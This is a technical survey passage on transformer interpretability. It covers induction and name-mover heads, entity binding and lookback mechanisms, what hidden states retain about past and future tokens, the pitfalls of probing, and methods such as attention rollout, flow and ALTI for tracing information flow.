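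Elhage and colleagues identified the induction circuit in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. They multiplied the previous-token head's OV matrix into the induction heads' QK matrix, and the eigenvalues of the result were overwhelmingly positive, as expected if the induction heads match a token with the copy of it that the previous-token head wrote. The circuit needs at least two attention layers because the induction heads have to read the previous-token head's output.

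In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by their behavior because weights are harder to analyze in large models. They fed models a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, so that ordinary knowledge of which words go together would not help. An induction head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one and raises that token's logit. In the models they studied, these heads formed in a narrow window early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and the models became much better at using earlier context at the same time. Ablations support a causal link between the heads and this improvement in small models, but the paper's evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

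Olsson and colleagues also suspected that induction heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones, which would let them do tasks such as translation. Later work found something close to this, though partly in different heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. They ended a repeated random sequence with a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then replaced the first occurrence of the word with other tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. Next, they patched in one head's output from the intact run at the position just before "w". If this made "ax" more likely one step later, the head had presumably passed on more than the next token.

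The heads that scored highest on this test overlapped little with those that copy the next token. These word-copying heads tend to attend to the end of a word, where the model has been able to combine its parts. Feucht and colleagues ablated each group separately in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the word-copying heads (which they call concept induction heads) made the model worse at translating and finding synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Ablating the token-copying heads made it fail at copying nonsense. It could still copy a list of English words after either ablation. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

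The two kinds of head thus carry the same English word separately and in different forms. They are only partly redundant, as results on longer texts show. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension instead of repeating it exactly, and Llama-2-7b paraphrased the sentences it was supposed to copy.

Induction can copy a token exactly even when the match that triggers it is only approximate. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, that responds to rhyme. At the end of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches the vowel sound, and its OV circuit copies the line break.

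### Copying a name or a pointer to it

The name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues studied why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John" with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. They found four heads in the eighth and ninth layers that affect the name movers' queries. These S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend from the last position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and write a signal that lowers the name movers' attention to "John", leaving most of their attention on "Mary".

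Part of the signal identifies the name "John", but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes the larger part as "don't attend to the first name" or "don't attend to the second name", depending on where "John" first appeared. This position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with the position information altered, they got at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with less than 8% when the sentences had a different repeated name in the same position.

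These heads therefore copy a pointer, or information about where a name is, while the name movers copy the name itself. A probe for the name "John" could do badly on a signal that only indicates the first or second name, even though that signal determines the model's answer.

The circuit also fails in a way its mechanism would predict. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the second mention of "John". Both names then occurred twice, and GPT-2 small preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred "John" 0.4% of the time.

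Wang and colleagues assigned 26 heads to the circuit, including two that write the negative of the name they attend to and several that take over when the name movers are ablated. With all other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one. The circuit is still incomplete, because a search found groups of heads whose removal had effects on the circuit and the whole model that differed by as much as 87% of the original preference. The mechanism may be less tidy in GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly affect the answer don't attend to the two names.

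### Binding and lookback

Pointers become more important when a text contains several pairs to keep apart. If it places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model must somehow bind Bob to Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it adds a shared label, or binding ID, to both members of a pair. The state at the k-th country would then be a sum:

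state = f(country) + b(k)

Here, f depends only on which country it is and b only on which pair it belongs to. If this is right, swapping the countries' b vectors should swap which person the model matches with which country. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the states of many first and second countries to estimate the difference between b(1) and b(2), then added this difference to one country's state and subtracted it from the other's. LLaMA 30B's accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's b vectors had the same effect. When they swapped both, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. Swapping the states' positions by changing their position encodings also made little difference, so b doesn't just encode position in the text.

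The label has to reach the question before a head can use it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) traces this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct using short stories. For example, Bob might fill a bottle with beer and Carla a cup with coffee, and the prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains.

Prakash and colleagues describe a mechanism they call a lookback, in which the model gives each character, object and drink a label for its order of appearance. The model copies the labels for "Carla" and "cup" to the state at "coffee", where they serve as an address, and by way of the question to the last position, where they serve as a pointer. An attention head forms a query from the pointer and a matching key from the address, then copies the information stored with the address to the last position. In a lookback, the model copies the labels to both positions,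 whereas an induction head only needs the earlier token copied to the next position.

The model performs two lookbacks in sequence. The first retrieves the label "second drink", and the second uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching the last position with states from another story. That story had different drinks and introduced its characters and objects in the opposite order, and its answer was "tea", the first drink. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the model's answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story, because the state there meant "first drink". Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as it would if the state contained the word.

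Someone who patched only layers 34 to 52 and checked for "tea" would wrongly conclude that the last position had no information about the answer yet. Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. They suggest that lookbacks are useful because the model processes the story before the question shows which information is needed, so it helps to store information with an address and retrieve it later.

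But these stories all had only two characters, and order labels work less well in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) separated three kinds of pointer by patching the last position. For example, the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and is asked what Tim loves. The patched state comes from another text, where Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. If the state points to a place in the list, the answer should become "jam". If it points to Ann, the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to the answer "pie", it should be "pie".

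With 20 pairs, position in the list almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it did so only about 20% of the time, and the models relied more on the other two pointers. Many of the remaining errors there were answers from neighboring pairs. A combination of all three pointers predicted the models' output distributions with 95% agreement, and the pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Pointers are therefore redundant too, though each works best in different circumstances.

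Questions such as "Who loves tea?" require the direct pointer. Because "Tim" comes before "tea", the causal mask prevents the model from storing "tea" as an address at "Tim".

### Several jobs per head, several heads per job

The heads described so far each have one job, partly because researchers chose a narrow task first and then looked for heads that help with it. Luger and colleagues built a tool, HeadVis, to show what a head does on ordinary text. One early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known for comparing line breaks to work out how long a line is. It also connects the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776, and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs. Even so, the researchers had to test every year to find that the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not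 for later years.

The token a head attends to can also be misleading about what the head copies or responds to, because an earlier head may have copied information there from another token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to an unrelated word "a". A middle-layer head then attended to that "a" from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", with a weight of 0.87. The middle-layer head tends to connect places that don't belong together, and replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08.

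Luger and colleagues found the explanation by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also used this approach to explain attention patterns. Outside researchers can now look for similar cases in open models with the public version of HeadVis, which covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

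Some evidence also suggests that one job can be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for one attention layer in an 18-layer model. The substitute had 100,000 features, and each could move between positions using any weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers limited each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because a feature that can use every head has more freedom to fit the data.

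A single job may also be spread across attention heads in different layers. Jermyn and colleagues reported, as a preliminary result, that a sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behavior that can be understood only by looking at several heads together.

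The same experiments give an idea of how many dimensions a head copies for each job. Jermyn and colleagues had expected two distinct types of job: simple associations, which move a single dimension, and induction, which needs many dimensions to copy arbitrary tokens. They grouped features that used the same combination of heads, since these read from the same places and differ only in what they move. A large group would then correspond to a job that copies many dimensions. But the group sizes followed a smooth curve, with many small groups, fewer large ones and no gap between them. A job may therefore use anything from one dimension to a large part of the 64 available to each head in GPT-2 small.

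## What later positions retain about earlier and future tokens

Attention heads in every layer copy information to the last position of a text, so the state there could reflect everything that came before, and in principle it does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that a decoder-only transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different last-token states. Recovering the text from such a state is much harder, both for a probe and for the model's later layers.

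### Different texts, different states

The proof treats the distance between two states as a function of the model's weights. Let r(s; θ) be the final-layer state at the last position of prompt s, given weights θ. For two prompts s and s′, the function

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

is zero exactly when the two states coincide. Matrix products, softmax, normalization and smooth activation functions are all real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper, which has no area. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. For example, a head at the last position could attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ.

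Random starting weights then have zero probability of producing a collision, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. The result covers all prompts up to a fixed length at once because there are only finitely many of them, as *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) stresses.

But different texts can produce different states without their tokens being readable from those states. Suppose a vocabulary has 999 tokens, numbered 001 to 999, and a single number encodes a whole text by listing its token numbers in order after a decimal point. The number 0.417052993 then encodes tokens 417, 052 and 993. Every text gets a different number, but a linear probe cannot extract the third token from it, and rounding to six decimal places deletes that token.

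Rounding also limits the theorem, which assumes exact real numbers. At 16-bit precision, a state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Choosing one of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so an arbitrary sequence of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits, and some of these sequences must share a state. Ordinary text is far more predictable, so collisions may never happen in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no collision in any model or layer they tested. The closest two states in Llama 3.1 8B were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

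Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the states at every position of a layer. At each position, it appends candidate tokens to those already recovered until the model reproduces the observed state. In GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in 28 seconds on average. They left recovery from the last position's state alone to future work.

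Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also started from the states at every position, but they searched with a continuous vector and converted it to a token only at the end. Their most thorough setting recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, taking 27.5 seconds per token. Most failures were on common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbors.

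A transformer's own components cannot search like this, because a head or a neuron reads a state once, through fixed weights. The theorem also holds for an untrained model with random weights, so it does not show what a model has learned to store.

### Tokens at and before a position

A linear probe comes closer to what a later layer could read. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, an early Google model without a causal mask. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the states back to the input embeddings. After the last of the 12 layers, the map's output was closer to the right token's embedding than to any other in the sequence 93% of the time. The sequences averaged 58 tokens, so this was far easier than picking the right token from the whole vocabulary.

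The form of this information changed across layers. A map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of the tokens in the last two layers. A token's influence on its own state also shrank. Brunner and colleagues computed how strongly each state responds to small changes in each input embedding. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total response after the first layer, but only 14.4% by the sixth. The token was still easy to identify from its state, so a state can retain nearly all the information about its own token even when it mostly reflects other tokens.

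In decoder-only models, some positions lose information about their own token. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe predicted the current token, the next one or one of the three before it. On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell only gradually across layers. But at the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy for both fell sharply in the early layers. The same happened at the last token of words that the tokenizer splits.

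Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a related meaning. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces such pieces with a representation of the whole word. This would fit their later finding that word-copying heads tend to attend to the end of a word.

Information about both tokens remains in the model, but a linear probe can no longer read it from the state at "Wars". "Star" remains readable at its own position, because the causal mask prevents anything at "Wars" from affecting that position. According to the injectivity theorem, even the final state at "Wars" almost surely still identifies both tokens.

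Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the probes failed on names because names were too rare in their training data. The first and middle tokens of names showed a much smaller drop, and sequences from names were about as rare in that data as other sequences.

The evidence linking the drop in accuracy to whole words is weaker. Feucht and colleagues used this drop to divide Wikipedia articles into units. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the multi-token units they recovered were words or names, but in Llama-3-8b only 5% were. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary four times as large, and many of its units were longer expressions such as "gold medalists".

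### Tokens still to come

A state can also contain information about tokens the model has not yet produced. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the open model GPT-J predicts "New". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the state at "in" also indicates that "York" will follow. Their most successful method was to insert this single state into a run on an unrelated prompt made of ten trained vectors. They then added "New" to the input and checked whether the model continued with "York". At some middle layers, the result matched GPT-J's own continuation more than 48% of the time.

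The method supplies "New", so part of this success doesn't require any information from the state. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, was right 20.1% of the time. The test included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably also made the later tokens easier to predict. Accuracy was 26% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where the probability was above 90%.

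Linear maps from the state to the later prediction did much worse. Either decoding the information requires the model's own layers, or the trained prompt contributes some of the answer.

Even a correct prediction of "York" does not show that GPT-J planned two tokens ahead, because a state that represents the city would help predict both "New" and "York".

### Positions that collect summaries

Some positions seem to collect information about a whole phrase. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Attention heads at the last position read the sentiment directly from "incredible" and "enjoyed", and also from the second "movie", where other heads had written it.

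To test whether such summaries matter in real movie reviews, Tigges and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative text. Removing the component along this direction at every position reduced the accuracy above chance by 76%, and removing it only at commas lowered it by 36%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the information there must have come from other positions. The model also gets the sentiment from elsewhere, since more than half of the above-chance accuracy remained after the removal at commas.

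Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied prompts that give a few labeled examples before the case to be classified. They proposed that labels such as "Positive" collect information about their examples in early layers, and that the last position reads this information from the labels in later layers.

An intervention by Wang and colleagues on GPT2-XL and GPT-J supports the first half of this account. They prevented the label words from attending to any earlier text. This changed the models' answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect when done in the last five layers or for random other words.

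The evidence that the last position draws on the label words in later layers is mostly correlational. In those layers, attention from the last position to each label predicted the model's answer with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. But the model could have already reached its answer by another route, with attention following that decision. A compression test gives stronger support. When Wang and colleagues replaced the examples with precomputed states of the label words, the model ran 1.8 times as fast and lost little accuracy, so those states contained most of the information it needed.

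*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in a trace of a single prompt. At every layer, attention heads wrote more to the label positions and the arrows in the prompt than to the words of the example sentences. The comparison measures only the size of what the heads wrote, which could be large even if it isn't a summary.

Reliance on punctuation differs between models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that set the states at chosen positions to zero. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance on questions stayed high when almost all states except those at periods and question marks were zeroed, and it collapsed when only those were zeroed. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient only in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it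 was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. Heavy reliance on punctuation may therefore be peculiar to GPT-2.

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from the input lowered scores on a test of general knowledge and a test on long texts. The deletions also damage the grammar of the text, which could explain the lower scores as much as the loss of positions where the model could store context.

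Research on faster text generation gives only limited evidence about what later positions retain. While generating, a model caches the keys and values of all earlier positions. In *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let each new token attend to only a small part of this cache, and accuracy stayed close to that of full attention. But the useful positions change as the text goes on, so a position that one token can ignore may be essential to another. Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much their selection changes the information about where a head attends, but this limit does not show what the chosen positions contain.

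### Features the next prediction does not need

As *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes, probes have found information in the residual stream that goes beyond the next-token prediction. This is puzzling at first, because language models learn by predicting the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain it by following the gradient, the signal that tells the training algorithm how to adjust the weights. For a state at position i, they split the gradient into three parts:

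total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from the prediction made at position i itself. The pre-cached part comes from predictions at later positions, whose attention heads can read the state at i. The shared part comes from all paths that bypass this state. The shared part matters because the model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at the others.

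Rofin and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained on random games of Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The model represented these squares anyway, though less accurately than the relevant ones. They then retrained the model on the same data in the same order and added up how much each part of the gradient had contributed to its representation of the squares.

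| Part of the gradient | Relevant squares (95% interval) | Irrelevant squares (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For irrelevant squares, the direct part was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two parts were positive. The shared part is especially important for counting copies. A probe may find a feature at a position where nothing will use it, because the same weights compute it at positions where it is useful.

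Pre-caching, or storing information for use at later positions, still matters for language. When Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and blocked the gradients that run from later predictions back through attention, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well with the gradients blocked, so simple syntax does not depend on pre-caching.

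Retraining a large model in this way would be too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead removed one sparse autoencoder feature at a time from position i and measured the change d(j) in the prediction of each later token j:

Q = [d(i+2) + d(i+3) + …] / d(i+1)

A high Q means the feature matters more for later tokens than for the next one. Features related to code and other formal text were more likely to have an extremely high or low Q.

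The same experiment bears on Future Lens. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single state. The maps relied less on high-Q features than on low-Q features. This suggests that states predict later tokens mainly because features that help predict one token also help predict its neighbors, and less because information is stored specifically for later use.

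Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, asked whether most of the computation at a position serves later tokens. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and divided it into 46,080 components, each one MLP neuron or one dimension of an attention head's output. A typical prediction got 90% of its net support from 57 of them. Oskin kept these and set all other components at that position to zero, then compared the result with that of keeping an equal number of randomly chosen components.

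For the token being predicted, keeping the right components worked far better than keeping random ones. The answer's lead over its nearest rival shrank by 10.84 logits, compared with 36.18 for random components. For later tokens, which components were kept made almost no difference, even 512 tokens further on. Oskin concludes that the rest of the model is not mainly storing information for later tokens.

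However, both conditions delete more than 99.8% of the components at the position. If those components stored information for later tokens, both conditions would remove nearly all of it and do equal damage. The comparison therefore shows only that the components behind the current prediction are no more useful to later tokens than random ones. Loss on the next 16 tokens rose by 0.090 in one condition and 0.071 in the other. It is unclear how much of this increase came from losing stored information, since later heads also had to read a highly unusual state. Copies of that information at other positions could also have kept the damage small.

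### What a probe contributes by itself

The main objection to probing is that the probe may supply the information itself, for example by inferring it from correlations in the text. A probe at "Garden" could learn that "Square" often comes just before it, and so name the previous token even if the state contains no copy of "Square". The bigram baseline in Future Lens addresses this problem. Token erasure is less vulnerable because the text is the same at every layer, so correlations in the text cannot explain why accuracy falls across layers.

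A probe can also memorize the property from its training labels, and control tasks with random labels are meant to reveal this. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, the first score would mean little. It would be more convincing if the probe scored only 60% on random labels. However, control tasks do not help with correlated text, because random labels do not correlate with the surrounding text.

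Two other baselines are to predict the property directly from the raw input and to probe an untrained network. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used both and then tested whether the model uses what the probes found. They trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. D is the digit's place, counted from zero on the right:

digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

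For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15, so the answer is 15. Three separately trained models averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of N and B.

The formula suggests that a model would compute Bᴰ, then the quotient N / Bᴰ, then the answer. Linear probes seemed to confirm this: at the position of D, they recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00, where 1 is perfect, and the quotient with 0.96. A linear prediction from the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50, so simple correlations with the input did not fully explain the probes' accuracy.

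The other baseline, untrained networks, was less reassuring. In some cases, probes recovered the intermediate values from these networks almost as well as from trained ones, presumably because even random attention heads mix N and B into the position of D.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the position of D. They replaced the keys and values there with those from another problem, but only for attention from the output positions. If the models read the quotient there, changing N or B should have changed the answer. When the other problem differed only in N or only in B, the models gave the original answer every time. When it differed only in D, they gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient was decodable at that position, but the heads that supplied the output copied only D from it.

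The quotient could still have reached the output by another route, so Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task alone. They found a set with about 20% of the connections that reached 93.40% accuracy. In this set, N, B and D traveled to the output mostly separately. These connections are nearly sufficient for the task, but the full models may also use the quotient somewhere.

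## Estimating information flow from attention weights

Above the first layer, attention weights are a misleading guide to where information came from, because the states that a head reads already mix information from different positions. In the Zambia example, one layer's weights pointed to the word "a", although the information there came from the name of a charity.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two algorithms for tracing attention back to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the attention weights over all heads in a layer. This gives a matrix A, whose row i lists how much position i reads from each position. The skip connection also passes on the state at position i itself, so Abnar and Zuidema average A with the identity matrix:

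Â = ½A + ½I

Attention rollout treats each entry of Â as the fraction of a state that comes from a given position one layer down. Fractions multiply along a path through several layers, and the totals for different paths add up. Matrix multiplication does both:

R = Â(L) · … · Â(2) · Â(1)

Here are three tokens and two layers with identical attention weights:

| Position | Attention weights | Averaged with the identity | Rollout over two layers |
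|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | (0.44, 0.56, 0) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.15, 0.75) | (0.21, 0.23, 0.56) |

The first token reaches the final state at position 3 by three paths. The path through position 1 contributes 0.1 · 1, the one through position 2 contributes 0.15 · 0.25, and the one through position 3 contributes 0.75 · 0.1. The total is about 0.21.

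Attention flow treats the same entries as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow between the final state and each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe share its capacity. In the example, the three paths to the first token carry 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1, for a maximum flow of 0.35. The maximum flows for the second and third tokens are 0.30 and 0.75. The three maximum flows add up to more than 1 because the algorithm computes each one separately. Flow ranks the first token above the second, while rollout ranks it below, so the choice of algorithm affects the ranking even in this small example.

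According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), flow gives broader patterns than rollout and better reflects a model's internal redundancy. But the algorithm adds up the capacities of two paths whether they deliver the same name or different names, so flow doesn't measure how many copies of a name arrive.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both algorithms on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The last layer's raw attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a small version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, they compared against gradients instead, and all three methods correlated only weakly, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14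 for flow.

The six-layer model had no causal mask. With a mask, both methods favor early tokens, so Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each state can attend to. In the example, position 1 can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. With 12 identical layers instead of two, rollout's last row becomes about (0.89, 0.08, 0.03), although position 3 gives half its attention to itself in every layer.

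### Lengths and directions

A head copies the vector a(i, j) W_O W_V x(j) from position j to position i, but rollout uses only the attention weight a(i, j). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of the whole vector instead. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose transformed vector W_O W_V x(j) has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to one whose transformed vector has length 2. The contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.2, so the second position contributes more than twice as much as the first, with a ninth of its attention weight.

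This happens systematically in BERT. Its heads give large weights to the separator token between two passages, but the larger the weight, the shorter the transformed vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones, while the attention weights hardly depend on how common a word is.

A year later, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) added the skip connection and the normalization step. They computed how much of a state after the attention block comes from other positions rather than its own. The averages for BERT-base depend heavily on what the calculation includes:

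| Basis of the estimate | Share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97% |
| Attention weights averaged with the identity, as in rollout | 49% |
| Vector lengths, heads only | 85% |
| Vector lengths, with the skip connection | 22% |
| Vector lengths, with the skip connection and normalization | 19% |

After an attention block, most of a position's state therefore still comes from that same position. The share from other positions was 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large, so each block mixes less in deeper models. Rollout's fixed half-and-half split overstates the mixing, and the error compounds across layers. If each of 12 layers keeps 81% of a state, about 8% reaches the end without passing through another position, but if each keeps 51%, only 0.03% does. The lower estimate of mixing fits the finding that a linear map can still identify most of BERT's input tokens from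 its last layer.

Lengths ignore direction, so they miss cancellation. Suppose three positions contribute the vectors (4, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 2), which add up to (1, 2). By length, the first two matter most, although they largely cancel out. ALTI, a method that Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, scores each contribution T(j) by how close it is to the sum y:

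p(j) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − T(j)‖₁)

c(j) = p(j) / [p(1) + p(2) + …]

The norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the example, ‖y‖₁ is 3 and the three distances are 5, 6 and 1, so the third position gets all the credit. This is arguably too strict, since the first vector gets no credit even though removing it would change the sum from (1, 2) to (−3, 2). To trace several layers, ALTI multiplies the matrices of c values as rollout multiplies Â.

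To test this, Ferrando and colleagues deleted up to half the words in a text, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. For BERT on sentences from movie reviews, the average drop was 0.317 with ALTI's ranking but only 0.074 with rollout's. Direction accounts for much of the improvement. When they used the Euclidean norm for both methods, scoring by closeness gave a drop of 0.300 and scoring by length gave 0.134. Deleting words can change a prediction by making the text strange, but that problem affects every ranking in the comparison.

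ALTI still leaves out the MLP blocks. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a score called Value Zeroing that covers the whole layer, including the MLP.

### From mixtures to a prediction

A token can make up a large part of the final state without affecting the next word. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines ALTI with direct logit attribution in a method called ALTI-Logit. For each layer, ALTI-Logit computes how many logits each position's state adds to the predicted word through attention, then divides them among the input tokens in proportion to their shares of that state. If two states add 10 and 4 logits to "time", and "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, "upon" gets 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6 logits.

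Accounting for earlier mixing helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction. In sentences where a verb has to agree with a distant subject, ALTI-Logit identified the subject better than a version that treated each state as containing only its own token.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with 29,000 sentences in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. A method scores 1 if it always ranks the subject first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on GPT-2 small but 0.62 on Llama-3.2-1B, while a rival method, AttnLRP, scored 0.63 on GPT-2 small and 0.81 on Llama-3.2-1B. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. The test assumes that a model relies on the grammatical subject.

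AttnLRP distributes the logit backward through every component, including the MLP blocks, queries and keys. ALTI-Logit stops at the MLP blocks and takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what the heads copied but not why they attended where they did. In the Mary sentence, it therefore doesn't show how the second "John" shifts the name movers' attention toward "Mary".

### How few connections a prediction needs

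*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses ALTI's closeness score to select the connections that matter for one prediction. The algorithm starts from the final state at the last position and splits it into the vectors that were added to form it. The MLP output is one such vector, and each attention head supplies a separate one for every position it reads. The algorithm keeps the vectors whose share of the sum exceeds a threshold, moves to the states they came from, and repeats these steps until it reaches the input. It needs only one run of the model. For 50 examples of the Mary task, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

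Ferrando and Voita expect only a small fraction of connections to be important, but they do not report what fraction their threshold keeps. The threshold guarantees some sparsity, so a sparse route is weak evidence that the model depends on few connections. In GPT-2 small, the attention block at the last position of the 14-token Mary sentence combines 169 vectors, one for each pairing of 12 heads and 14 positions, plus the existing state. Their shares add up to 1, so fewer than 25 can remain at a threshold of 0.04, however evenly the model spreads its information.

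Better evidence is that, on the Mary task, the routes consisted largely of heads that earlier researchers had found by patching. They also included several heads that were active in nearly every sentence, whether or not a name was repeated. These heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. But they did not check whether GPT-2 still gives the right name using only the selected connections.

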